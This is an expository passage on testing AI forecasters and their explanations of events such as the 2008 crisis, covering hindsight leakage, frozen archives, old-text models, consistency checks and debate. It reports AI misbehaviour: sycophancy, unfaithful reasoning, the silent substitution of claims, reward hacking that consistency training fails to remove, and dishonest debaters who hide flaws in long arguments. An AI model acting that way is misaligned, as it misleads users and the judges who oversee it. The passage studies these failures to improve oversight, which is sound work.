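The forecaster does best by ignoring the documents. The organisers could remove this incentive by showing the documents to both groups, but only if they knew the documents existed. A persuasive falsehood that reaches everyone can improve the scores, because it makes the two groups easier to predict.

AI forecasters would be especially prone to this. Two groups of copies of one model could predict each other almost perfectly and both be wrong. Groups of different models would also share many errors, as the studies of model judges found. Evaluators can look for shared errors by mixing in questions whose answers will become known and checking whether the groups tend to err in the same direction. For a question about 2008, they should also choose groups with different theories of the crisis, though every member will still know how it ended.

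## Testing on past events without hindsight

Evaluators can score an AI system's forecasts immediately if the forecasts are about past events. They tell the system to suppose that it is, say, March 2008, ask how likely a severe recession is within two years, and compare the answer with what happened. Researchers call this backtesting. Thousands of past outcomes are already known, so a day of backtesting can produce more scored forecasts than years of waiting for future outcomes.

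Backtesting can also test claims that an outcome was bound to happen. Take an AI system's claim that a severe recession was inevitable once Bear Stearns needed rescuing in March 2008. If good forecasters using only the information available that month would have given a severe recession a 25% chance, nobody could have known from that information that it was coming. The recession could still have been inevitable, because the decisive facts may have been hidden in the banks' accounts.

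Testing AI systems on past events such as the 2008 financial crisis is difficult because nearly all of them were trained on text that describes the outcome. Hindsight leakage occurs when a model uses knowledge of the outcome that it is supposed to ignore. This knowledge can come from the model's training text or from documents it finds while searching for evidence.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

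The simplest remedy is to tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models, which newer ones have since overtaken, with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Some questions concerned events before every model's knowledge cutoff. On these the models were in simulated ignorance, because they had probably read the answers and had to disregard them. The other questions concerned events after all the cutoffs, so the models were in true ignorance.

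Human forecasters had found the two sets similarly hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 (lower is better), so the models should have done about equally well on both if the instruction worked. Without the instruction, the models were far more accurate on the earlier questions. The instruction removed only 48% of this advantage on average, with 33% removed in politics and geopolitics and 91% in business. Li and colleagues suggest that models remember elections and wars better because so many people write about them. People have also written a lot about the Lehman crisis, so models may remember it well too.

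The researchers also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions settled in the last three months of 2024. Only DeepSeek-V3.2's training data could have included the answers.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Brier score, late 2024 | Brier score, after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | around the end of 2024 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek was much more accurate than the other model on questions whose answers it could have read, and slightly less accurate on questions that were new to both.

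Li and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step and checked the reasoning for facts from after the permitted date. Models trained specifically to reason wrote reasoning free of later facts in 98.8% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the other models, and their reasoning was more often logically consistent. Yet they kept a larger advantage on the earlier questions, 0.097 points of Brier score compared with 0.067 for the other models.

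In one case, a Gemini model had to estimate the probability that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned that wars seldom end so quickly and that 10 to 20% was a sensible starting point, then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. The reasoning shows no sign of hindsight, and a well-informed person at the time might also have said 4%. Researchers can detect leaked knowledge of the outcome only by comparing scores over many questions.

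An explanation can therefore look free of hindsight and still depend on it. Suppose an AI system has to describe, from the standpoint of August 2008, which dangers the financial system faced. It might cite only articles from that summer. But if it knows that Lehman failed, it can pick out the articles that worried about Lehman and pass over those that worried about other firms. A grader who checked the date of every source would find nothing wrong. (People have the same difficulty, since Fischhoff's participants could not set aside an ending they had been told.)

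*TEMPO* (2026) describes a way to train a model, rather than instruct it, to reason only from evidence that predates each question, by rewarding it when it does. This could stop the model from citing later facts, but the model might still use its knowledge of the outcome to choose which earlier facts to cite.

### How much a faint memory helps

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaked forecast as a mixture of the model's honest forecast and the true outcome:

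forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the model simply repeats the answer. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score, which squares the error, shrinks by (1 − w)². Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens. With w = 0.5 the forecast becomes 70%, and the Brier score falls from

(0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 to (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09.

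A model that half remembers an outcome therefore gets 75% of the benefit of remembering it perfectly. The benefit is greatest for outcomes that surprised people at the time, because forecasts made without hindsight were furthest off. Those are often the events that people most want explained.

The usual check for a leak is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. But this difference can appear without any leak, because a model's knowledge of the world grows stale after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only questions settled after the models' cutoffs, whose answers the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still did better on the older questions.

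This qualifies the results of Li and colleagues, because some of DeepSeek's lead on the late-2024 questions may come from having read more of that autumn's background news. The 48% figure may be imprecise for a similar reason. A sudden jump in error at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak, because background knowledge fades gradually while knowledge of outcomes stops. Li and colleagues found jumps of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, each at the model's own cutoff. Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in other leading models and found one clear case. They found no significant leak at the cutoff in five models that the usual check would have flagged. The size of the leak probably varies a lot between models and questions. There is stronger evidence that telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not reliably work, since *OracleProto* (2026) reports that a separate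 study, ExAnte, reached the same conclusion.

### Frozen archives

A model that searches the web can find the outcome even if it wasn't in the training data. Restricting the search to pages dated before the outcome does not prevent this. A page of share prices may keep the same date for years while its contents change daily, and newspapers add outcomes to old articles. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model remove search results that were too recent or gave the answer away. The scores of five forecasting models fell by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. The drop may slightly overstate how much leaked answers had raised the scores, because the filtering model had access to the right answers and sometimes removed early articles that only pointed towards them.

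Frozen archives avoid hindsight by storing documents as they stood at the time. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments dated January 2024 to January 2026. Nine small models answered 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with and without access to the posts written before a chosen date. Access improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The largest relative improvement was 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179.

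The posts helped most with sports and awards, which Reddit users had discussed in detail. In entertainment, access to the posts spoiled 31 more answers than it corrected. Most of these questions were about whether a certain song would top the American charts that week. Few songs do, so a model without the archive was usually right to answer no. With the archive, it found posts by fans predicting a hit and treated their enthusiasm as evidence. An archive from 2008 would likewise contain much confident commentary that turned out to be wrong.

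The choice of questions probably makes the archive look more useful than it is. The researchers kept only questions for which a model judge with access to the outcomes had found strong evidence in the posts.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a larger archive of 18.8 million news articles and had 12 models forecast 230 events, each at several dates. Searching the archive made all 12 more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell from 0.650 to 0.554 on a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. Polymarket prices at the same dates scored 0.498, better than any model, although traders may have known things that were not in the archive. Forecasts improved most between dates when a lot of new evidence had appeared and hardly at all when little had, as one would expect if the models were using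 the evidence and not remembering the outcome.

With such an archive, evaluators would not have to wait for new events to test whether an explanation helps other forecasters. Suppose an AI system says that a strike collapsed because the union had run out of money. An evaluator could give two groups of forecasters the archive up to a week before the collapse and ask one group to look into the union's finances first. If that group's forecasts are no better than the other's over many similar cases, the proposed cause was not much of a warning sign. Even if they are better, that would not prove that the lack of money caused the collapse.

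Limiting a model to an archive of documents from before the outcome stops it from looking the outcome up, but the outcome may still be in its training data. Both projects avoided this problem by choosing events that happened after the models were trained. That isn't possible when testing a current model on the Lehman crisis, because its training data already covers how the crisis turned out.

### Models that have read only old text

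Some researchers therefore train new models only on text from before a chosen date. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare an ordinary model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. They argue that no instruction can fully remove such knowledge, so the model must never acquire it. The table gives the size of three such projects. The figures for Ranke-4B, their own family of models, come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of similar models in Polish. A token is a word or part of a word.

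| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |

Keeping later text out of a model's training data is difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, asked their model who was president of the United States in 1936, and it correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932. The model had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get in because old books often have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights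 Act of 1964. They traced this to a long-running series that the library had catalogued under the year of its first volume.

To check a cutoff, researchers measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and the less probable the text, the greater the surprise:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes.

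Surprise measures how improbable a text is under a model, in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter. An 80-letter description has a surprise of 1 bit per byte if the model gives it a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, and 1.5 if the probability is 2⁻¹²⁰. Luo and colleagues measured this for descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For the models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it stayed roughly level. For Talkie, surprise on nearly 5,000 events from The New York Times also rose after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s.

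The measure depends on which sources a model has read, as *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) showed with a set of Chinese models. One had read only text selected as older than 1840. Its surprise, relative to a modern model's, was 33% higher for events after 1840 than for events before 1820. Adding court records from later reigns and some later books, which increased the text by only 2.7%, cut this difference to 16%. Results with and without the added text began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records start, so the rise in surprise did not mark 1840 as the cutoff. None of Liu's tests detected the modern material that Liu knew was still in the training text, such as thousands of notes by an editor from 1924.

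A model trained only on old text may assign a low probability to a description of a moon landing because the words are unfamiliar, so a low probability does not show that an event was unforeseeable. To test whether the First World War was foreseeable, researchers could take a model trained only on text up to 1913 and compare the probabilities it assigns to two similar sentences, one saying that the great powers went to war in August 1914 and one saying that they stayed at peace.

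### Why weak models prove little

If a model trained on text up to 1913 fails to predict a war, it may just be bad at forecasting. Luo and colleagues asked several models about events that happened before the models' training cutoffs and that a modern model could describe correctly. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some other correct information for only 6.2% of these events, compared with 34.5% for Talkie. On a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, where guessing would score 25%, TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and Talkie scored 49.8%. Talkie's score was about the same as that of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 65.9%.

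Part of this gap comes from the language of the test. When the researchers rewrote suitable questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen's fell to 54.0%. Errors in scanned text and the limited supply of old writing also limit these models. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old English text exists to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT of 2022, which would be far behind the best models of 2026.

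Poor recall also hides how much later information leaked into the models' training data. TypewriterLM correctly recalled at most 0.1% of events after its cutoff by the same strict standard. But it recalled only 6.2% of the history it was supposed to learn, so it would probably fail to recall most of what leaked in as well.

For 2008, the most useful models come from families with a new training cutoff every year, which economists built to test financial forecasts. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions one, ChronoGPT, with versions from 1999 to 2024. A version with a 2007 cutoff was not trained on accounts of Lehman's bankruptcy, so researchers could ask it how likely a severe recession was and how that probability would change if the government rescued every failing bank. They could score only the first answer, because the government did not rescue every bank, and even then a single outcome is little evidence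 of how good the forecast was.

### Could anyone tell what would matter?

The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present. He argued that even this chronicler could not say which events historians would later consider significant, because that depends on what happens next.

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Predicting history*, using nearly two million cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, about one in 1,100, for the official record of US foreign policy. The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed when it was sent from labels such as its level of secrecy and whether it was meant for the president. They also trained a program on the text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978, along with the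 historians' choices for those years. They then tested how well each method picked out the 168 cables that the historians chose from 1979.

| Method | Cables picked | Correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Trained program | 200 | 27 | 141 |

Only about 2% of the cables that seemed most important at the time made it into the official record. The program's picks were right 13.5% of the time. This figure somewhat understates its performance, because 83 of its 173 wrong picks dealt with the same subjects as cables the historians chose, and the historians could not have read all two million. The labels are also only a rough guide to what the diplomats thought, since a cable can be secret without being important.

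Both methods missed more than 80% of the chosen cables. The program gave one of its lowest scores to a short, unclassified message about a policy against hiring gay people. The message looked like routine administration in the 1970s, but historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

An explanation that moves smoothly from one significant document to the next contains hindsight, even if every document is genuine and predates the outcome. A frozen archive can have the same problem if researchers fill it only with documents that historians later cited, because the selection gives the model clues about what happened. To recreate what people knew at the time, researchers also have to include travel schedules and warnings that came to nothing.

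## Consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether an AI system's answers to related questions can all be true together. An evaluator can sometimes use one to show that two answers can't both be right, even without knowing what would have followed a rescue of Lehman. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a rescue would have made the recession milder and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it would not have. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong.

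### Betting against a contradiction

To someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely, a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true is worth 0.60. A bettor could therefore sell this system a bet on a milder recession for 0.60 and a bet against it for 0.50. Exactly one of the two bets pays out, so

bettor's gain = 0.60 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.10.

The gain is the same whichever claim is true, so nobody needs to know what would have happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when the probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce them all.

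Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten checks. To measure a contradiction, they imagine a bettor trading with a market whose opening prices are the system's probabilities and whose prices move with each trade. The violation is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. If a system gives a claim the probability p and its denial the probability q,

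violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Probabilities of 60% and 50% give a violation of about 0.01, the threshold the researchers chose for failing a check. The violation is smaller than 0.10 because the prices move against the bettor. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points off 100%, but their violation is 0.057. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 100%, since a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance.

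### Whether inconsistency predicts error

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, which newer ones have since overtaken, on questions from forecasting websites and questions written from news articles, all about events that happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The table shows what each check requires for claims A, B and C, and how closely the forecasters' violations correlated with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means forecasters that contradicted themselves more were less accurate.

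| Check | Requirement | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Both and either | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Both | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Either | the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
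| Either, in two parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| One condition | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditions | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With and without B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. The simplest check, on a claim and its denial, was unreliable, and on the news questions the forecasters that did worse on it were somewhat more accurate. Part of the overall correlation exists because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. A second measure of inconsistency,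 which allows for random noise in the answers, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Correcting the contradictions did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. After four rounds of enforcing the denial check, the failure rate on that check fell from 43% to 9%. But the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and the failure rate on the check for "both" rose from 20% to 65%. When the program enforced the rewording check instead, the Brier score improved slightly, to 0.175.

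### Results from newer models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests whether all the probabilities in a set are consistent with each other, instead of checking one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to be in various ranges, putting each question in a separate conversation. In one case the answers were 40.0% for a small fall, 38.3% for a small rise and 81.7% for one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.3%.

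The largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked averaged 0.002 against the most coherent model and 0.199 against the least coherent. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have affected their accuracy.

The number of contradictions also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. When the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, saw all 14 questions about a stock together, its contradictions almost vanished. An evaluator who wants to find contradictions in an account of the Lehman crisis should therefore ask the questions in separate conversations. Contradictions increased when the user added irrelevant remarks, such as having had coffee that morning, and increased most when the user expressed optimism about the stock or a gut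 feeling that the probability was 70%.

Most models now pass simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested understood that two outcomes may exclude each other or that one may include the other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that the remaining failures mostly occur when a model has to reason about something it can only infer. In one example, a newspaper reports that a textile plant will not close, and the model has to judge from the paper's record whether it is careful. The correct probability that the paper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

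0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%.

Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities separately. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Four models had contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, although GPT-6.1 Sol's were small. In every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors. This is partly unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

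Potash also checked whether models confuse the outcome among cases that received a treatment with the outcome if every case had received it. In one question, technicians had charged some batteries slowly and others fast. They had mostly used slow charging on batteries from an older production line, which kept their capacity better under slow charging than the other batteries did. Of the slowly charged batteries, 67.35% had kept most of their capacity. If technicians had charged every battery slowly, the figure would have been 60.5%. When asked for this second figure, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 67.35%, although its answers about each production line were all correct and implied 60.5%. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. These were the only two clear failures on this check.

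### Checks for causal accounts

Evaluators can adapt these checks to explanations of one-off events. One way is to split an alternative into the paths it could have taken. With invented figures, suppose a system says that a rescue of Lehman would have meant temporary loans with 50% probability, a guarantee to complete the Barclays sale with 30%, and public capital for all large banks with 20%. It gives these paths a 40%, 50% and 70% chance of a milder recession. Its answer about a rescue in general should then be

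0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 49%.

If the system instead says 70%, its answers conflict. (Human experts also contradicted themselves when Tetlock and Lebow had them break the possible endings of the Cuban missile crisis into specific scenarios.) The evaluator should not assume that 49%, the figure implied by the system's separate answers, is the better estimate. In Potash's experiment, the implied figure was closer to the truth than the model's direct answer only 39 to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

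An evaluator can also reverse the question, asking in one conversation whether the recession would have been milder after a rescue and in another whether it would have been at least as severe. A system that answers yes to both has given a plausible argument for at least one false conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that leading models often constructed reasoning to support an answer they were already biased towards. A change of wording can also lead a model to use different facts, but the researchers concluded that this did not fully explain the pattern.

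If a system explains an outcome by a mechanism, it should apply the same mechanism to similar cases. Suppose it attributes the severe damage from Lehman's bankruptcy to money market funds, which held the firm's debt and lost money on it, causing investors to flee. The evaluator could ask what would have happened if Bear Stearns had gone bankrupt in March 2008. If the system predicts little damage, it should cite a relevant difference, for instance that the funds held less of Bear Stearns's debt, which a specialist can look up. This check is less strict than the arithmetic ones, because two crises always differ in some way and an articulate system can usually find a difference to cite.

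The answer should also stay the same when the user's apparent politics change. One user might say they dislike government bailouts before asking about Lehman, and another might say they distrust bankers. The system can choose different examples for the two users, but it should give both the same probability of a milder recession. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a failure to meet this requirement. They point out that each answer can look sensible by itself, so the problem appears only when someone compares the answers.

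Asking the same question again would not reveal such a bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that decision models such as Jev, which return probabilities instead of text, were more consistent than leading language models when they judged the same pair of answers twice. Yet when the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. In Yanjie He's test of policy findings, taking a majority vote over repeated answers also left most errors in place.

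### Requests for a distorted history

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* shows how much a user's request can change a model's account of the past. The researchers paired factual and revisionist accounts of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. The revisionist accounts are documented distortions promoted by governments or political movements. One event is the 1957 explosion of a Soviet nuclear waste tank, which contaminated villages in the Urals. In the revisionist account, it was a minor industrial accident, and reports of radiation were rumours or foreign lies.

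Five medium-sized models wrote about each event in 11 formats, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts. Some requests were neutral and others explicitly asked for the revisionist account. Three model judges voted on whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The table shows the share of answers that the judges did not find closer to the factual account.

| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist account |
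|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The share rose sharply in every model, but the two columns measure different things. A model that writes a propaganda speech on request is following an instruction and might still describe the event correctly if someone sincerely asked what happened. A fairer test of consistency would have users reveal their views and then ask a neutral question. The models are also well behind today's best, and no professional historians took part in the study.

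Of the answers to neutral requests that strayed from the factual account, at most 4.2% endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often, the models left out or softened the worst facts, or presented both accounts as equally valid. An answer that calls a famine "agricultural difficulties" may not contradict any other answer the model gives, so a consistency check can easily miss it.

### The reversed-outcome test

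A reversed-outcome test checks whether an AI system would explain any outcome it was given. The evaluator gives the system a false outcome and sees whether it explains that outcome as confidently as the true one.

The idea goes back to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who in 1949 reviewed *The American Soldier*, a study of US troops in the Second World War. He listed the opposite of six of the study's findings as if they were the real results, suggested why each might seem obvious, and only then revealed that he had reversed them. One was that soldiers from the countryside were in better spirits than soldiers from cities, which seemed natural because rural soldiers were used to hardship. If the real findings had come first, readers would have thought those obvious too.

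To run the test on an AI system, an evaluator needs events that the system does not remember. If someone tells it that Lehman survived, it will probably just correct them. The evaluator could use little-known strikes or local reforms instead, give the true outcome in half of the cases and the opposite in the rest, and ask for an explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system confidently explains 90% of the true outcomes and 80% of the false ones. For a reader who thinks a stated outcome is equally likely to be true or false, a confident explanation raises the probability that it is true only to

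0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) = 53%.

The evaluator should also ask the system how surprising the outcome was. A good analyst can suggest reasons for an unlikely outcome while saying that the opposite was more likely. A system fails the test if it rates both an outcome and its opposite as unsurprising. Fischhoff's participants did much the same when they judged that whichever ending they had been given was likely all along.

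No published study seems to have run the full test on language models' explanations of historical events, but some have come close. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) had a model pick the real conclusion of an experiment from three options, such as housing vouchers reducing employment, increasing it or having no effect on it. This tests whether a model can recognise the truth when it sees the alternatives, which a user who asks why vouchers increased employment doesn't provide.

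*How good is my story?* (2024) gave models tables showing which factors had raised or lowered another program's prediction, and asked for an explanation in words. It then reversed every direction in the tables. The models mostly explained the false tables as given, but with some models, up to 30% of the directions in the text matched the original table, compared with an expected 4% or so. These models had apparently replaced implausible claims with plausible ones without telling the reader. An evaluator who tests a system with a reversed outcome should therefore check whether it openly questions the false outcome or explains a different one without saying so.

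### Coherent and wrong

An account can pass every consistency check and still be false. A system could keep a complete list of possible histories, with probabilities that total 100%, and answer every question by adding up the probabilities of the relevant histories. A claim and its denial together cover every history exactly once, so their probabilities also total 100%. Rewording a claim does not change which histories it covers, and if A implies B, every history that includes A also includes B. The system therefore passes all ten checks, whatever probabilities are on the list. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent.

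Causal beliefs can be consistent with each other and wrong in the same way. In the earlier interest-rate example, one forecaster believed that rate cuts cause recessions, when they actually reduce the risk. If that forecaster also believes that no other factor affects both the bank's decisions and the economy, their answers are as consistent as those of someone who knows the truth.

| Probability of a recession | Believes that cuts cause recessions | Knows the true effects |
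|---|---|---|
| Overall | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| When the bank chooses to cut rates | 41% | 41% |
| When the bank chooses not to cut rates | 22% | 22% |
| If someone imposes a cut | 41% | 27.5% |
| If someone rules out a cut | 22% | 40% |

The bank cuts rates half the time, so both forecasters' overall figure is the average of 41% and 22%, as it should be. No bettor can guarantee a profit against either forecaster. The first can also pass the causal checks, for example by saying that cuts frighten investors and applying this to every case, whoever is asking. The two forecasters disagree about what a cut does, so at least one coherent account is false. Separate data on weak and strong periods would refute the first forecaster, but those data come from outside the forecaster's own answers.

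Consistency checks can refute an account but never confirm it, because a false account can also be consistent. When a check fails, at least one answer must be wrong, but the check does not show which. Coherence correlates with accuracy on questions with known answers, which may help an evaluator choose between systems, but the correlation may not hold for counterfactual history. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models to people with certain brain injuries who sincerely give coherent, confident but false reasons for what they have done.

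### Training systems to be consistent

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train models to be consistent, partly because this often doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A developer can reward a model for giving compatible answers about Lehman without knowing what a rescue would have done. But the model can earn that reward without learning anything about the crisis. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the denial check, the rewording check and the check with and without B. It would fail the check with one condition, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards useful and specific answers.

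Consistency training can also strengthen a mistake that a model usually makes. Suppose a model gives the same wrong cause for a crisis in nine out of ten wordings of a question and the right one in the tenth. The easiest way to make its answers agree is to change the tenth, which would make all ten wrong.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. The training reduced some faults, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score a model), but made others worse, especially sycophancy. This seems to conflict with the hope that consistency training will cure sycophancy, but the result may depend on what varies between the questions. If developers reword a question but keep the user's opinion in every version, a model can become more consistent by always agreeing with the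 user. The researchers advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to check for new faults afterwards.

Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI system invent new checks that the first is likely to fail, so that a model can't just learn to pass a fixed list. This would make contradictions easier to find, but it would not catch a model whose answers all followed correctly from a single false explanation of the Lehman crisis.

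## Debate between AI systems before a judge

An AI system can give a false account of the Lehman crisis without ever contradicting itself, so comparing its answers may reveal nothing. Debate adds a second AI system, which argues for the opposite answer. A judge who knows less than both systems decides which answer is right, and this judge can be a person or a weaker language model. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

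### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

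"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to check how long a passport takes, rather than compare everything about the two places. If the first debater switched to Hawaii, it would lose, because it would be conceding that Alaska was the wrong answer.

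The same narrowing works on calculations too long for the judge to do. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers are below one million, and how many of those are below 500,000. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent picks that half, the debater gives counts for its two halves, and after about 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could guide a judge with limited time to the right answer on a very large class of problems called PSPACE. A judge who can only check one written answer is limited to a class called NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

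The method depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments, and began with a small one in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the program was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance.

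The liar in this game could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Debate needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues remark that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests of the method with human debaters, mainly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters used vague language and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers devised rules against this, but found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can locate.

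Their simplest example uses a huge number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but not which one. If the dishonest debater splits the range again, the honest debater still cannot tell which statement is false. Almost every step that the judge inspects will be correct.

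A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. It picks a claim that sounds relevant and might well be true, argues that the claim supports its answer, and repeats this many times. For example, an AI system could defend a false account of the Lehman crisis in 200 steps, only one of which is wrong. If the judge has time to check five steps and nobody knows where to look, the chance of finding the error is 2.5%.

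Honest debaters can also lose because of this problem. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. A historian who has studied dozens of banking panics might judge the 2008 crisis soundly and still lose to an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere.

### The prover-estimator reply

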